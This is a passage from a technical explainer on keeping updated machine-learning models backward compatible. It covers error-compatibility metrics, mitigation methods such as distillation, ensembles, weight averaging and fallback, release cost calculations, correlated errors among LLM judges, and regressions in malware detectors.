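| 1 | 20 | 33.6% | 6.94% | 79% |

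Training the new model to copy only the old model's correct answers worked less well than training it to copy all the old model's answers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new model can learn the old one's behaviour only from the full set of examples. Too much extra weight is also harmful. With $\beta = 20$, the new model made more new errors than it did without any distillation.

Distillation is less dependable for text. Xie and colleagues applied it only to training examples on which the new model was currently making a new error. Pooled over their seven language tasks, BEC rose with distillation from 73% to 79% when they retrained BERT base and from 67% to 77% when they replaced BERT base with BERT large. But on two of the seven tasks, retraining with distillation produced more new errors than retraining without it. Cai and colleagues found that training grammar parsers on the old parser's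 output made hardly any difference. They suspect this is because the old parser's output on its own training sentences was nearly identical to the correct answers.

### The old mistakes that come along

Distillation also keeps mistakes that an ordinary update would have fixed. When Yan and colleagues moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, focal distillation cut new errors from 4.89% to 2.90% of all photographs but raised shared errors from 20.96% to 23.42%. By the inequality above, this trade is worthwhile if downstream components catch more than about 19% of the shared errors, which is a modest requirement.

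The trade-off is much worse when the old model is weak. In another test, the old model was a ResNet-18 trained on half of the images, and the new one was a ResNet-50 trained on all of them. Focal distillation reduced new errors from 3.56% to 2.34%, but the overall error rate rose from 23.8% to 28.6%. Shared errors rose by six percentage points while new errors fell by 1.2, so downstream components would have to catch about 80% of the shared errors to offset the increase.

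The damage does not show in BEC, which rose from 85% to 92% in this test, almost as if the method had worked perfectly. Part of that rise came from the additional shared errors. Without them, and with the same new errors, BEC would have been 90%. Anyone who uses distillation should therefore also check the number of fixed errors, which fell in this test from about 15% of all photographs to 9%.

### Ensembles

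Much of the disagreement between an old and a new model comes from chance in training, and averaging reduces chance. An ensemble consists of several models trained with different random seeds, whose scores for each category the system averages before choosing an answer. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, worked out what this does to new errors. If each single model's scores for an image vary around a mean $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, the difference between the scores of two ensembles of $m$ models each is approximately normal:

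$$z_{old} - z_{new} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_{old} - \mu_{new},\ \frac{\Sigma_{old} + \Sigma_{new}}{m}\right)$$

If both ensembles use the same design and training data, their means are equal, so the difference between them shrinks towards zero as they grow, and they give nearly the same answers. If the designs differ, a systematic difference remains however many models the developer adds. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 to check this and found that the differences between random ensembles were spread out much as the formula predicts. In a smaller test with two breeds of dog, averaging three models mainly removed new errors on pictures that the old model had placed far from the border between the breeds.

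Yan and colleagues used an ensemble of 16 ResNet-18s as the old model and another 16 as the new one. New errors fell to 1.7%, with a BEC of 93%. As such ensembles grow, their accuracy soon stops improving, but new errors continue to fall. Unlike distillation, ensembling doesn't use the old model, so it doesn't train the new model to copy its mistakes.

But these results require both the old and new models to be ensembles, and most developers have a single old model. Xie and colleagues replaced one BERT with a majority vote of five. BEC across their tasks rose from 73% to 87% when all the models were BERT base, but only from 67% to 73% when the new ones were BERT large. Distillation did better in the second case, as the formula would lead us to expect, because averaging can't remove a systematic difference between two designs.

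An ensemble of 16 models also needs 16 times as much computation for every answer. ELODI (Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition), the method of Zhao and colleagues, moves this cost to training:

1. Train eight copies of the new model with different seeds.
2. Average their scores on each training example.
3. Train one more model on the true labels and on those averages.
4. Put only this last model into use.

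Step 3 adds a loss on the $K$ categories with the highest scores, where $z_k$ is the new model's score for category $k$ and $\bar z_k$ is the ensemble's average:

$$L_{LDI} = \sum_{k \in \text{top } K} (z_k - \bar z_k)^2$$

Ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories were enough to reduce new errors. When the new model gives a wrong answer that the old one didn't, the old model had usually ranked that wrong category near the top.

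The table compares the methods when a ResNet-50 replaces a ResNet-18. The first four rows come from Yan and colleagues and the rest from Zhao and colleagues, whose ordinary ResNet-50 was slightly better.

| Method | Old model's error rate | New errors | Shared errors | BEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2% | 4.9% | 21.0% | 81% |
| Penalty on new errors | 30.2% | 3.8% | 20.6% | 84% |
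| Focal distillation | 30.2% | 2.9% | 23.4% | 89% |
| Ensembles of 16 | 26.1% | 1.6% | 20.6% | 93% |
| Ordinary training | 30.2% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 83% |
| Ordinary distillation | 30.2% | 3.2% | 25.2% | 89% |
| Ensembles of 8 | 26.3% | 2.0% | 20.5% | 91% |
| ELODI | 31.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 91% |

ELODI halves the number of new errors and adds few shared ones, but it requires nine training runs per version. It also worked for BERT on a set of news articles, raising BEC from 84% to 95%. In both tests, however, Zhao and colleagues had also trained the old model with ELODI. A developer whose old model was trained without it shouldn't expect the same gain from the first update.

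For that situation, they propose a second term that pulls the new model towards the old one:

$$L_{total} = \lambda L_{LDI}(h_{new}, \text{ensemble}) + (1 - \lambda) L_{LDI}(h_{new}, h_{old})$$

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* combined an ensemble of eight new models with one ordinary old model for an update that added ImageNet categories, and BEC on the original categories rose only from 68% to 72%. The benefit should grow with later updates because an ELODI model isn't trained to match any particular predecessor, so all versions trained this way stay fairly compatible with one another.

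### Averaging the weights of the old and new models

If the new model has the same design as the old one, a developer can average the two models themselves. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continue training the old model on the old and new data together, then mix the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from before and after:

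$$\theta = \alpha\, \theta_{old} + (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{new}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer new errors, but beyond some point accuracy falls back towards the old model's. They tested this with RoBERTa on requests to a voice assistant, questions to a bank and news articles. These are the BECs after adding training data:

| Method | Voice assistant | Bank | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the pretrained model | 80% | 78% | 72% |
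| Continue training the old model | 83% | 88% | 79% |
| Average with the old weights | 92% | 94% | 88% |
| Average four new models first, then with the old weights | 95% | 96% | 91% |

Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary retraining in every case, so when new errors fell, shared errors had to increase. For the voice assistant, simple averaging reduced new errors from 3.3% to 1.4% of requests, while shared errors rose from 13.3% to 15.2%.

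The method depends on training the new model from the old model's weights. When Schumann and colleagues instead retrained from the pretrained model, the new weights were about three times as far from the old ones, and averages of the two were inaccurate at most mixing proportions. Averaging also failed to help in one of the tests with added categories, where one of the four news topics was new. At the accuracy of ordinary retraining, it left about as many new errors (3.6% compared with 3.5%). The old model had never seen the new topic, so it could help little with it.

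Among the methods that change the model, weight averaging is the easiest to adjust. It needs no extra training and adds no computation when the model is used, and a developer can change $\alpha$ in minutes if users complain about new errors. The alternatives that Schumann and colleagues timed, which keep the weights near the old ones during training, made training take 1.1 to 1.9 times as long and require retraining for every setting. Averaging the two models' output probabilities worked about as well as weight averaging, and slightly better with new categories, but it requires running both models on every input.

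Developers can often adapt a language model's weights but can't repeat its original training. For such cases, *MUSCLE*, by Echterhoff and colleagues, proposes a compatibility adapter, a small set of additional weights that takes much less compute to train than the whole model. According to Sheng and Lu, the developer trains the adapter between the two versions.

### Protecting the original categories when adding new ones

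Updates that add categories are the hardest to make compatible. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of ImageNet categories, focal distillation raised BEC only from 66% to 71%, and ensembles did no better.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* deals with the cause that it identified, the shrinking lead of the correct category over its closest rival. During training it adds a bonus $k$ to the scores of all new categories:

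$$L_\Delta = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \Delta_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + \Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for an original category} \\ k & \text{for a new category} \end{cases}$$

For example, a photograph of a cat might score 5 for "cat" and 4.5 for the new category "lynx". Training adds a bonus of 1.5 to the lynx score, raising it to 6, so "lynx" wins and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Once "cat" wins despite the bonus, it leads by more than 1.5 in use, where there is no bonus.

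The bonus alone makes the model less likely to predict the new categories, so the method adds focal distillation from two models, the old one and an ordinary new one trained on all categories. On ImageNet, new errors on the original categories fell from 9.2% to 6.1%, and BEC rose from 68% to 75%. Shared errors also fell slightly, and the error rate over all categories was almost unchanged (32.8% compared with 32.9%).

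This improvement comes with more errors on the new categories, whose error rate rose from about 37% with ordinary training to 41%. These figures follow from the two published error rates, because the new categories make up half of the test photographs. If the developer made the update mainly to recognise the new categories, the improvement may not be worth the extra errors, which a BEC measured on the original categories won't include. The developer also has to train the second reference model and find a suitable bonus, which was 1.5 for ImageNet and 4 for CIFAR-100.

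### Keeping the old model in service

Other methods leave the new model as it is and ask the old one for a second opinion. This works especially well for tasks with many possible answers, such as parsing. Cai and colleagues have the new parser propose ten candidate answers for an input $x$, then choose the one to which the old parser gives the highest probability:

$$y^* = \underset{y \,\in\, \text{candidates}_{new}(x)}{\arg\max}\ p_{old}(y \mid x)$$

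The candidates have to differ enough to offer a real choice. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the best way to get them. Cai and colleagues left it on while the parser was in use, so each run gave a slightly different answer.

For the voice-assistant parser, moving from the smaller to the larger version of RoBERTa, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | New errors | Shared errors | BEC |
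|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model alone | 87.0% | 3.2% | 9.8% | 76% |
| Distillation | 87.7% | 2.0% | 10.3% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87.6% | 2.7% | 9.6% | 78% |
| Old model chooses, 10% dropout | 88.0% | 1.3% | 10.7% | 89% |
| Old model chooses, 30% dropout | 87.5% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 94% |

Letting the weaker model choose improved accuracy, perhaps because the two models choose different wrong candidates. More dropout produces more varied candidates of lower quality, which reduces new errors but also lowers accuracy somewhat. With 30% dropout, the system fixed about 2.5% of the requests, while the new model alone fixed 4.5%.

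Both models must stay in memory, and generating ten candidates takes ten times the computation, though the runs can happen in parallel. Choosing among the candidates is fast, and the old voice-assistant parser scores them about five times as quickly as it generates answers. The method makes less sense for an ordinary classifier with a short list of labels. If the candidates included every label, the old model would pick its own answer and the update would have no effect.

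A classifier can instead choose between the two models' answers when they differ. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, by Träuble and colleagues, takes a probabilistic approach to this choice. The basic logic is simple. Let $q_{old}$ and $q_{new}$ be the probabilities that each answer is right, and suppose that one new error does as much harm as $r$ fixed errors do good. The system should then use the new answer only if

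$$q_{new} > r\, q_{old}$$

If the new answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the old one has a 25% chance, the rule selects the new answer as long as a new error matters less than 2.4 times as much as a fixed one. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which have to come from labelled data or well-calibrated confidence scores.

Zhao and colleagues report a BEC of 83% for their version of Träuble and colleagues' approach, the same as with ordinary training. Their version uses the rule to produce training targets for a single new model, so this isn't a fair test of the original.

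In gated fusion, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2023 for language-processing models, a learned gate mixes the two models' predictions. In its simplest form, such a mixture is

$$p(y \mid x) = g(x)\, p_{old}(y \mid x) + (1 - g(x))\, p_{new}(y \mid x)$$

where the gate $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. This differs from a fixed average because the system can rely on the old model for some kinds of input and on the new one for others. The gate needs training examples of its own, preferably ones that neither model has seen, since both look more reliable on their training data than they are.

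### Sending only the risky cases back

Running two models on every request may take too much compute, so Sheng and Lu tried selective fallback. They ranked requests by the estimated risk of a new error and let the old language model answer the riskiest 10%. They compared two kinds of risk signal: the new model's confidence and the differences between the two models. The table shows their three published cases.

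| Update and task | New errors | Repaired with confidence | Repaired by comparing versions | Accuracy change when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school maths | 45 | 18 | 12 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 26 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 17 | 0 | 5 | +1.8 points |

Falling back on the old model repairs some new errors but also brings back old ones, and in the first case the errors it brought back outweighed the repairs. Gemma is the clear success, but the numbers are very small. The fallback repaired five of 164 programming tasks and broke two, which raised BEC from 75% to 81%. Sheng and Lu picked the signal after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

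The two kinds of signal also need very different amounts of compute. The old model runs on only 10% of requests when the signal is confidence, but on every request when the signal compares the two versions. The comparison signal that worked for Gemma also needs the old model's complete answer each time. The system then has both models' answers to every request, so it might as well choose between them every time.

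### Changing the downstream component instead

Sometimes the best response to new errors is to leave the classifier alone and adapt whatever uses it. In the sorting office, 32 of every 1,000 letters went astray after the update, mostly because nothing checked the 3s that the new classifier read as 8s. Suppose the engineers extend the street-name check to every digit that the classifier reads as an 8, and the check again catches nine in ten mistakes. It then catches 27 of the 30 new errors and 18 of the 20 old ones, so 5 letters in every 1,000 go astray.

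Making the classifier more compatible would achieve less. If a training method raised BEC from 40% to 80% at the same accuracy, the classifier would make 40 shared errors and 10 new ones. The original check would catch 36 of the shared errors, so 14 letters would still go to the wrong place.

The extended check requires some programming and about 130 more street-name checks per 1,000 letters, if all digits are equally common. The office keeps every improvement in the new classifier, because the classifier doesn't have to repeat old mistakes. Tripathi and colleagues made the same kind of repair when they rewrote the prompts for a new language model.

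This works when there are few downstream components and the new errors follow a pattern. A rule can cover 3s that look like 8s, but not errors scattered over a thousand categories. A learned corrector needs fresh examples of the new model's output with correct answers, and reviewers need time to learn where the new model fails. This work must be repeated for each component, so if fifty teams depend on one classifier, even ELODI's nine training runs may take less effort than fifty separate repairs. A developer who doesn't know who uses the classifier can't ask them to adapt.

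Keeping the old model in service alongside the new one, by contrast, takes little work to set up, but the company pays to run a second model on every request.

The choice also depends on what the developer or customer has access to:

| Access | Suitable methods | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and the old model's predicted labels | Penalty on new errors | Further runs to find the right weight |
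| Training code and the old model's scores | Focal distillation | Running the old model during training; fewer fixed errors |
| Training code and a large computing budget | ELODI | Nine training runs per version |
| Training code, for an update that adds categories | Margin-preserving training | A second reference model; more errors on new categories |
| Weights of both models, if the new one continues from the old | Weight averaging | Storing the old weights |
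| Weights of a language model, without its original training process | Compatibility adapter | Training the adapter |
| Outputs of both models, including the old one's probability for a given answer | Old model chooses among candidates | Several runs of the new model and one check by the old |
| Outputs of both models, with confidence scores | Choice between answers, gated fusion or selective fallback | Running the old model on some or all requests |
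| Outputs of the new model only | Changes to rules, prompts, correctors or review | Work on each downstream component |

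## Deciding whether to release the update

Whether to release an update depends on what its new errors will cost and what its fixed errors will save. Both amounts depend on what happens downstream, so each kind of error needs its own price. If $N$ is a number of test items and $c$ an average cost per item, the update changes the total cost by

$$\Delta = N_{new}\,c_{new} - N_{fixed}\,c_{fixed} + N_{shared}\,d_{shared}$$

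Here $c_{new}$ is the cost of a new error after any mitigation by downstream components. The saving $c_{fixed}$ is the former cost of a fixed error, minus any harm that a downstream component now does to the correct answer. The change in the cost of a shared error is $d_{shared}$, which is zero if the new model gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence. The update is worth releasing if $\Delta$ is negative and the savings outweigh the one-off cost of switching.

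In the earlier corrector example, the new model's 80 fixes removed only 20 final errors, or 0.25 each, because the corrector had already been repairing some of the old errors and now spoiled some of the new model's correct outputs. All 50 new errors got through the corrector, so $\Delta$ is 50 − 80 × 0.25 = +30, which matches the rise from 55 to 85 final errors.

### A low score to accept and a high score to reject

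Suppose an insurance company uses a classifier to send emails to the right department. The old model misdirects 1,000 of every 10,000 emails. Staff know its usual mistakes, so forwarding a misdirected email costs only £3 in working time. A new model misdirects 300, including 240 that the old model sent to the right department. Staff take longer to work out where these 240 belong, so each costs £6. BEC is only 20%, compared with a chance level of 10%, but the company should release the update because it cuts the cost of misdirected emails from £3,000 to £1,620 per 10,000 emails.

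Suppose a courier uses a classifier to find parcels that contain lithium batteries, which its airline refuses to carry. The old model makes 500 errors in every 10,000 parcels, all of them false alarms. A worker clears each false alarm by opening the parcel, which costs £2. A new model removes 100 of the false alarms but misses 20 batteries that the old one found. No later check catches a missed battery, and each one costs an average of £50 in fines and fire risk. Accuracy rises from 95% to 95.8%, with a BEC of 95% and a BTC of 99.8%, but the courier should reject the update because it saves £200 on false alarms and adds £1,000 in missed batteries for every 10,000 parcels.

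| | Insurance emails | Courier parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed errors | 940 at £3 | 100 at £2 |
| New errors | 240 at £6 | 20 at £50 |
| Shared errors, cost unchanged | 60 | 400 |
| BEC | 20% | 95% |
| Change in cost | −£1,380 | +£800 |

Few developers know exactly how much harm a new error does or how much a fixed error prevents. They can still divide the number of fixed errors by the number of new ones to get a break-even ratio. The update does more harm than good if a new error does more harm than a fixed error prevents by a factor greater than this ratio. The ratio is 3.9 for the emails, where that factor is only 2, and 5 for the parcels, where it is 25. For the ImageNet update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the ratio is 1.9, so the update could easily leave a user worse off if they had good defences against the old classifier's mistakes.

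The cost of a new error also falls as people and programs adapt to it. Suppose an update fixes 60 errors a week, saving £2 each, and adds 40 new ones that cost £5 each for the first eight weeks and £2 after that. The update loses £80 a week for eight weeks and then gains £40 a week, so it breaks even after 24 weeks. A developer who replaces the model every three months would never break even, because each version would be replaced soon after people and programs had adapted to its errors.

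Shared errors drop out of the formula if they do the same harm under both models. That is correct for choosing between the old model and the new one, but these errors still harm someone, and it may be the same person every time.

### People whom every version fails

A shared error raises BEC, but the person affected by it still gets a wrong answer after the update. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied whether such a person could get a correct answer from another provider. They used the HAPI records of three competing commercial services for each of three tasks: judging reviews, recognising emotions in faces and recognising spoken commands. They called an item a systemic failure if all three services got it wrong.

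Systemic failures were much more common than they would be if the services erred independently. On the Waimai food-delivery reviews, the three services had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 0.3% of the reviews, but they all failed on 6.5%.

Updates did little for items that all three services got wrong, and mostly fixed errors on items that another service already handled correctly. Across all year-to-year updates that raised a service's accuracy by at least half a point, items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

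Amazon's 2021 update is the paper's main example. On the Waimai reviews, it fixed 78 systemic failures and created 78 others, so the total stayed the same. According to the paper's introduction, none of 303 improvements fell on systemic failures, but 303 appears to be the net gain, meaning fixed errors minus new ones. The 78 fixes were 11.6% of all the fixes, which implies about 670 fixed errors and 370 new ones. The new errors make up 3.1% of the reviews, the same rate as the earlier estimate from the HAPI averages.

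Repeated failures can also concentrate in one group. Toups and colleagues used 656 photographs to examine two models that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. Compared with what would be expected if their errors were independent, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. Two dermatologists who judged the same photographs failed together even more often overall, but this did not differ significantly by skin tone.

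The study followed test items rather than people, so it doesn't prove that any individual failed with one service after another. Some items may also be hard for everyone. Among faces labelled by ten people each, systemic failures were more common when the labellers disagreed, but they also occurred on faces with an obvious expression. Difficulty could explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of all items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

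### Models that check one another

Overlapping errors cause a different problem when one model checks another's work. If both make the same mistake, the checker accepts the answer and nobody looks at it again. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers to exam questions. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted any wrong answer that they would have given too. Averaged over all pairs of 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

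Goel and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of 39 models and found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

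Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

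$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Human annotators disagreed on many of the test pairs, so some of the shared "errors" are probably defensible answers, and part of the correlation may be harmless.

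Even a perfect method of choosing among models fails where all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote or selection among their answers could be right on more than 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out this limit. A statistical model of joint failures fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same as a failure of every model.

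Choosing models from different developers only slightly reduces how often they make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models to tell true claims from false ones, then counted how often two classifiers accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another training method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two models fail together depends on their error rates as well as the correlation, so a less accurate but more independent checker may catch no more mistakes.

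Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picks a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would leave out only 0.3%. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because all the firms had the same job description, so 20 perfect models would all choose the same quarter and leave out 75%. The simulation mainly shows that the models agree, and they may agree because they are right.

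### Why this is no argument for new errors

These findings are good reasons to fix shared errors, but replacing them with new errors wouldn't help. When a developer updates one model in a group of checkers, the group can start failing on an item only if the updated model makes a new error there or switches to a wrong answer that the others also give. The 78 systemic failures that Amazon's update created were all new errors. An update without new errors can't increase the number of items on which every model fails. Raising BEC conflicts with fixing shared errors only if the developer raises it by leaving old errors unfixed, as distillation often does.

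Two models that check each other's work need to make different errors, because each has to catch the other's mistakes. When a new model replaces an old one, the old model no longer catches anything, so nothing is lost if their errors overlap. Overlap does matter if the developer keeps the old model running as a fallback, because it can correct only errors that the old model didn't make. With a BEC of 100%, it could correct none of the new model's errors.

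The developer of a checker should therefore measure how much its mistakes overlap with those of its previous version and those of the model it checks. The first overlap, BEC, shows whether people's knowledge of the checker's weaknesses is still valid. The second shows which mistakes will go unnoticed, and it matters more if nobody downstream has adapted to the checker's errors.

Known errors are better than new ones only if a rule or person deals with them. Otherwise, they do as much harm on average, and the best update is the one with the fewest harmful errors, whatever its backward error compatibility (BEC).

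Sometimes a company knows about a classifier's error and still can't work around it. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless files from popular office software that malware detectors tended to flag as dangerous. A company would normally add such files to a list of exceptions that identifies each one by a digital fingerprint. But these files were documents whose fingerprints changed every time someone saved them, so the false alarms kept coming back and frustrated users. The paper's solution was a detector that each customer could correct on the spot, though it wasn't the most accurate overall.

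### Malware detectors and content filters

Security classifiers need a different calculation because attackers choose the inputs. A single file in a test set of a million hardly affects the average, but an attacker who discovers that the detector misses it can send it to thousands of people. The update can let in malware that the old detector stopped. Attackers may already be exploiting the errors that both versions make, and those errors do more harm as more attackers learn about them.

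The same is true of a filter that removes illegal advertisements from a website. Suppose sellers have learned that the old filter misses any advertisement with digits in place of some letters. If the new filter misses them too, these shared errors raise BEC, but they are also the errors that sellers will exploit most. The website could write a rule to catch this trick, and the shared errors would then do little harm. Without such a rule, fixing the shared errors should take priority over avoiding an equal number of new errors that no seller has found yet.

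Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured how often updated detectors miss malware that their predecessors caught. They divided collections of Android apps into three-month batches and updated the detector with each batch. Most methods used little or no older data, because antivirus companies see hundreds of thousands of new samples a day and can't always retrain on everything. On one collection, updates typically caused new misses on about 3% of the malware for a small neural network and 6% for a simpler linear model. The paper describes these figures as shares of the malware caught before, but its formula divides by all malware. Dividing by the malware caught before would make them somewhat higher, about 4% instead of 3.5% for the worst neural-network update.

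The team then added focal distillation, which makes the new detector imitate the old one. The table has the neural network's results on their larger collection. BEC was calculated from the published averages, for malware only.

| Apps in the test | Training | Malware missed | New misses | BEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past and current | Newest batch only | 15.1% | 2.9% | 81% |
| Past and current | Newest batch, with distillation | 18.7% | 1.8% | 91% |
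| Past and current | All batches so far | 7.7% | 0.5% | 93% |
| Current and future | Newest batch only | 29.2% | 2.1% | 93% |
| Current and future | Newest batch, with distillation | 38.1% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Current and future | All batches so far | 28.9% | 1.0% | 96% |

The detector with the highest BEC also misses the most malware. On past and current apps, distillation avoided new misses on 1.2% of the malware but added shared misses on 4.8%, so it is worthwhile only if other defences catch about three quarters of the shared misses. On current and future apps, they would have to catch 87%. On the smaller collection, distillation cut new misses from 3.2% to 1.1% while total misses rose only from 16.0% to 16.3%, so other defences would have to catch only about 13% of the shared misses.

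Ghiani and colleagues conclude that avoiding new misses matters most where old threats return, and less where malware quickly becomes obsolete. Their results also support retraining on all the data when a company can afford it. On past and current apps, this halved the total number of misses and produced the fewest new ones.

An update can also introduce failures on adversarial examples, which ordinary test sets don't contain. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier fail. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers trained to resist such attacks. For each of 2,000 pictures, they searched for an alteration that would fool each model. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, 2% to 6% of the 2,000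 pictures became newly vulnerable, meaning that the search found a successful attack on the new model but none on the old one.

Training a new classifier to avoid ordinary new errors can make it far more vulnerable to attacks. In one update, focal distillation reduced new errors on unaltered pictures from 3.3% to 1.1%, and total errors from 12.9% to 5.4%. But attacks succeeded on 84% of the pictures, up from 41%, and 40% of the pictures were newly vulnerable. Distillation may not be the main cause, since the extra training used only unaltered pictures and the study didn't test such training without distillation. Still, a developer who measured only accuracy and BEC would have thought the update excellent. The study's own method, which includes attacks in the training, kept robustness almost unchanged on average but reduced new vulnerabilities by only 0.2 percentage points.

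### Limits to set before the test

The cost formula adds up all the errors, so many small improvements can outweigh one disastrous mistake. Developers can prevent this by listing cases that the new model must get right, regardless of its average performance. Good candidates include past incidents and inputs for which a mistake would be dangerous or illegal. These cases should stay out of the training data, and each should have several variants, since a model may learn one exact example without learning to handle similar ones.

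The list has to be short. If a new model makes new errors independently on 0.5% of such cases, it has a 78% chance of passing a list of 50 but less than a 1% chance of passing a list of 1,000. Developers who need a guarantee for more cases should enforce it outside the classifier. Antivirus programs do this with signatures, which identify exact copies of known malicious files, whatever the classifier predicts. But a slightly modified file no longer matches the signature, so the classifier still has to recognise variants.

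A separate limit on new errors for each group protects groups whose errors the overall average would hide, such as speakers with one accent or patients with one skin tone. If a test has $n$ items from a group and none is a new error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the group's true rate of new errors is still about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 items from that group.

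Testing many groups makes a harmless update more likely to fail a test by chance. If the update has an independent 5% chance of failing in each of 20 groups, it will fail in at least one 64% of the time. The developer should retest a failing group on new items before rejecting the update. A limit below the retraining baseline would also block most routine retraining, unless the developer uses a method that reduces new errors.

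Developers should set all of these limits before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a failure. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan for a medical device that uses AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and it can then make those changes without a new application. Limits on new errors for each group of patients would fit well in such a plan.

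### Live traffic and the way back

An update that passes these tests can next run in shadow. The new model receives the same live inputs as the old one, but the system records its answers without acting on them. This reveals errors on inputs that the test set lacks, at no risk to users. Automated downstream components can also run in shadow, to check that they still work with the new output. A shadow run can't show how people would adapt to the new model, because they don't see its answers.

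In a staged release, the developer then gives the new model a small share of the traffic and increases it step by step. Assigning whole users is better than assigning single requests, since a person who gets answers from both models at random can't learn where either one fails. Small stages usually reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If a service handles 50,000 requests a day and the new model gets 1% of them, an error that affects one request in 10,000 will appear about once every 20 days. The mandatory cases should therefore include rare but serious errors.

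*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure of this kind on a simulated robot arm that received six rounds of new skills. Each new version first had to pass checks of its connections to other software, permissions, behaviour and ability to recover from failure. It then ran in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and in shadow mode before it took control.

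When the researchers installed every new version, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the full procedure, it completed 67.4% of its tasks with no unsafe activations. Running new versions in shadow caught the 40% of regressions that the sandbox alone had missed. Because this was a simulation and the team deliberately included faulty versions, the numbers don't predict how often real updates fail. They do show that screening can lower task success, in this case by 5.5 percentage points.

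If problems appear after release, the developer can roll back to the old model, but in the same simulation, rollback worked in only 79.8% of the cases in which a version's behaviour drifted after activation. Rolling back a classifier is also an update, and every error that the new model had fixed becomes a new error. Going back from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 would have a BEC of 69% and introduce 4,640 new errors on the ImageNet photographs, nearly twice as many as the original update introduced.

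The harm from old errors that return after a rollback depends on how far everything downstream has adapted to the new model. In the first days, the old rules and habits are still in place, so a rollback restores a familiar situation. After a few months, engineers may have deleted rules that no longer seemed necessary and retrained correctors on the new model's output. The developer should therefore save the old rules, prompts and correctors with the old model, and restore them all at once. The developer should also decide before release which measurements will trigger a rollback, because it is best to roll back early, when there is still little evidence of trouble.
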